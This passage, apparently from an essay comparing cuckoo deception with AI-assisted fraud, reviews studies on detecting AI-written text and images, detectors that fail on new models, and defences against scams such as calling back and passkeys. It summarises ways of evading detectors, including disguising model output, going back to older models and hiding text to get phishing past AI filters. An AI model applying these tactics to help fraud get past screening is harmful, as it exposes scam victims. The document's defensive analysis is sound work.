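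The first of these signs did not last. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 14,262 papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. "Delve" and its variants appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Of 17 words that earlier researchers had linked to AI, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only 6 were still at least double their original level in 2026. One of those 6, "underscore", rose from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026.

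Newer models may use "delve" less, or authors may have learned to delete it. Counts from published papers can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, a warning about the word was out of date within about two years.

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that "delve" became more common in scientific abstracts and then less common, while the use of em dashes accelerated in all four collections it studied. But models differ greatly in how often they use em dashes. In tests of twelve models for *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Llama used none, while GPT-4.1 used about seven per 1,000 words and almost as many when told to avoid them. A message without em dashes could therefore still come from AI.

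A message with em dashes may also be honest. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that em dashes became more common in official US congressional press releases between 2021 and 2025. *SurfacePrint* (2026), which studies typographic patterns in language models' text, warns that trying to detect AI text can lead to false accusations.

### People who can recognise AI text

Some people were very good at recognising text from the models of 2024. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked readers to judge batches of 60 articles, half of them AI-written. Four people with little experience of using AI for writing caught 57 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as AI, so they were close to guessing, although they felt confident. Five people who often used AI for writing caught 93 per cent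 of the AI articles and rarely mislabelled a human one. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

The researchers had not trained the experienced readers, and what these readers had learned on their own did not always carry over to new models. One reader caught 87 to 100 per cent of AI articles in the first three batches, but only 5 of 30 from o1-pro, a new OpenAI model, and none when the researchers had o1-pro make its writing sound more human. This reader had taken informality as a sign of a human author. Another relied heavily on words typical of ChatGPT and did worse on articles by Anthropic's Claude. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other readers were using different cues. A group may therefore be safer if its members don't all learn the same warning signs.

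Russell and colleagues also turned the readers' explanations into a written guide and gave it to AI models. With the guide, GPT-4o caught 80 per cent of the undisguised o1-pro articles, up from 57 per cent, but only 1 of the 30 that o1-pro had disguised. Another model, o1, caught 13 per cent of the undisguised articles with the guide, down from 40 per cent without it. This shows that expertise can be hard to pass on in words, though people might use such a guide better than these models did.

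This experiment can't show whether experienced readers still recognise the output of 2026 models. That output still has a style that other AI models, at least, can recognise. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only 1 of 9,687 human ones. The best models could also explain their judgements, describing GPT as hedging its claims and favouring aphorisms, Claude as having a dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini as relying on clichés and invented quotations. A person could learn to look for these habits, though a fraudster could try to remove them.

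### When a new model breaks the detector

Software trained to recognise AI text has the same difficulty with new forms as people do. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite scientific abstracts that predated ChatGPT. They trained detectors on text from each company's older versions and tested them on text from the next one, allowing false alarms on 1 per cent of human abstracts.

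The detectors caught more than 85 per cent of the rewrites from 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6 per cent of those from GPT-5 and 3.8 per cent of those from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. In the cuckoo model's terms, generalisation was high for most new forms but dropped sharply for two. The two failures coincided with the largest changes in vocabulary, so the time since a detector's last update is a poor guide to whether it still works.

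A deceiver could also evade detection by going back to an old model once detectors had stopped covering it. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2 per cent of rewrites by GPT-4.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 versions. Using a separate detector for each version caught nearly every rewrite, but the false alarms added up, and 12 per cent of human abstracts set off at least one detector. A single detector trained on all the versions flagged only 0.8 per cent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Hosts would face a similar choice if they had to recognise many kinds of cuckoo without mobbing harmless birds.

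A commercial detector, Pangram, also labelled 80 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites as human. Desai and colleagues found that a newer version of Pangram detected 97 per cent of texts written entirely by AI. The two results are compatible because Nakajima and Mizuno tested human abstracts that AI had reworded.

### AI-made faces

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that observers can no longer tell AI portraits from photographs. People have rated AI faces as more trustworthy than real ones, although unease at an almost human face is supposed to help people spot them. In another experiment, the participants who made the most mistakes were also the most confident.

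Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested whether 165 people could tell photographs from AI images and found an average accuracy of 54 per cent, with little improvement over repeated attempts. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, so people may do better with ordinary ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that short training helped US intelligence analysts in 2024. But as *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) points out, image generators and the cues viewers know keep changing, so a result from one year may not apply to the next.

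### Honest messages from AI

Even someone who could recognise AI text perfectly would still have to decide whether a message was honest, because some legitimate writers also use AI without saying so. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) gives one example.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 emails are fraudulent, and AI wrote half of the fraudulent ones and a fifth of the honest ones. Someone who rejected every AI-written email would stop 5 frauds and lose 198 honest messages. In this example, AI authorship multiplies the odds of fraud by only 2.5, the ratio of a half to a fifth. Once honest senders use AI as much as fraudsters do, AI authorship is no longer evidence of fraud.

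### Defences that do not depend on appearance

A person who gets a suspicious call can hang up and ring the supposed caller on a number they already have. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, recommends placing the call yourself, and Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reports that the Gartner survey prompted calls for stronger verification. Calling back should work however good the imitation is, because the deceiver doesn't control who answers. A trial is still needed to show how often frightened or hurried people call back.

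The phone number used to check a message must come from another source, because in a callback scam the fraudster answers the number in the message. Calling back also can't help much when the victim knows the other party only through the scam, as in many investment frauds. Investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

Authentication can protect people even when a fake website looks identical to the real one. A passkey, a login credential stored on a device, works only with the website that registered it, so the fake site can't use it to log in. But a passkey doesn't stop a victim from willingly sending money. APWG reports that email attacks seeking wire transfers increased by 88 per cent, and that fraudsters tried to steal an average of $61,732 each time. Email systems can also verify which domain sent a message, but a fraudster who registers a similar-looking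 domain can pass that check.

Provenance records are signed data attached to an image or recording that show its origin and edit history. A valid record is useful evidence of origin whatever the image looks like, but it doesn't show that its maker is telling the truth. A missing record means little as long as most honest images lack one.

Shared automated filters can classify messages by purpose as well as style. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, identified phishing with 97.25 per cent accuracy and raised no false alarms in a set of 381 emails. That set is too small to show that false alarms would be rare enough in practice. Even if all 381 emails had been honest, the result would be consistent with a false alarm rate of about 0.8 per cent, which would block about 8 honest emails for every 10 frauds at the rates in the example above.

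An update to a shared filter protects all its users at once, without anyone having to remember or retell a warning. But a trick that beats the filter may also work against everyone who relies on it. Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails that used hidden text to get past both traditional and AI filters, according to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026).

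Czybik and colleagues also recommend reducing the personal information that people make public. However, in their study, people with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often, so removing only some of it may not help. People with more public information may have differed in other ways, such as their jobs.

### Cuckoos and AI compared

The comparison between cuckoos and AI deception is an analogy, not a result from any of these studies. In both cases, the deceiver benefits when its victims have learned to recognise something else. A female cuckoo keeps her colour for life, so even a strongly favoured colour would take decades to spread. A fraudster, however, can change the wording for every target, so each message can have the advantage that a cuckoo morph has only while it is rare.

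On the other hand, fraudsters can see which messages work, and this may reduce variety. A fraudster who found a message as tempting as the vacation email at UC San Diego Health would want to send it to everyone, and it would then become common enough for people to warn each other about it. Constant variation helps fraudsters most when it matters more that a message is unfamiliar than that it is tempting.

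Cuckoos and fraudsters cannot easily change what they have to do. A cuckoo of any colour has to lay in the host's nest, and a fraudster has to get the target to do something, such as send money or reveal a password. The warbler sees the cuckoo laying too late to prevent it, but a person can recognise a suspicious request before acting on it. A rule such as "never pay into a new account without calling first" applies whatever the wording or voice of the request.

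People can also share such a rule with millions of others at once, whereas a reed warbler's alarm reaches only its neighbours. Advice can lose detail as people pass it on, as it did in the *Bad Vaxx* experiment. But a rule about what to do may lose less than a description of what to look for, because it is short and people can follow it without recognising anything subtle.

Outdated warnings may do more harm to people than to warblers. A warbler that has learned about grey cuckoos seems to treat rufous ones much as it did before, but a person who has learned that frauds contain bad grammar may conclude that a well-written message is safe. In the cuckoo model, this would make generalisation negative, meaning that learning about one form leaves people more exposed to another than learning nothing would.

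A person who doubts a message can also usually wait, call someone or ask an AI system to check it, but a warbler has to react within seconds. However, people need to accept most of the messages they receive, including honest ones that AI has written, whereas a great reed warbler loses little by attacking harmless birds.

It is also unclear whether varied messages succeed because they defeat warnings between people. Fraudsters may vary their wording mainly to get past automated filters, in which case they would do so even if nobody warned anyone else. Researchers could test this by measuring whether a scam's wording changes faster after a public warning, especially in phone calls, which email filters don't screen.
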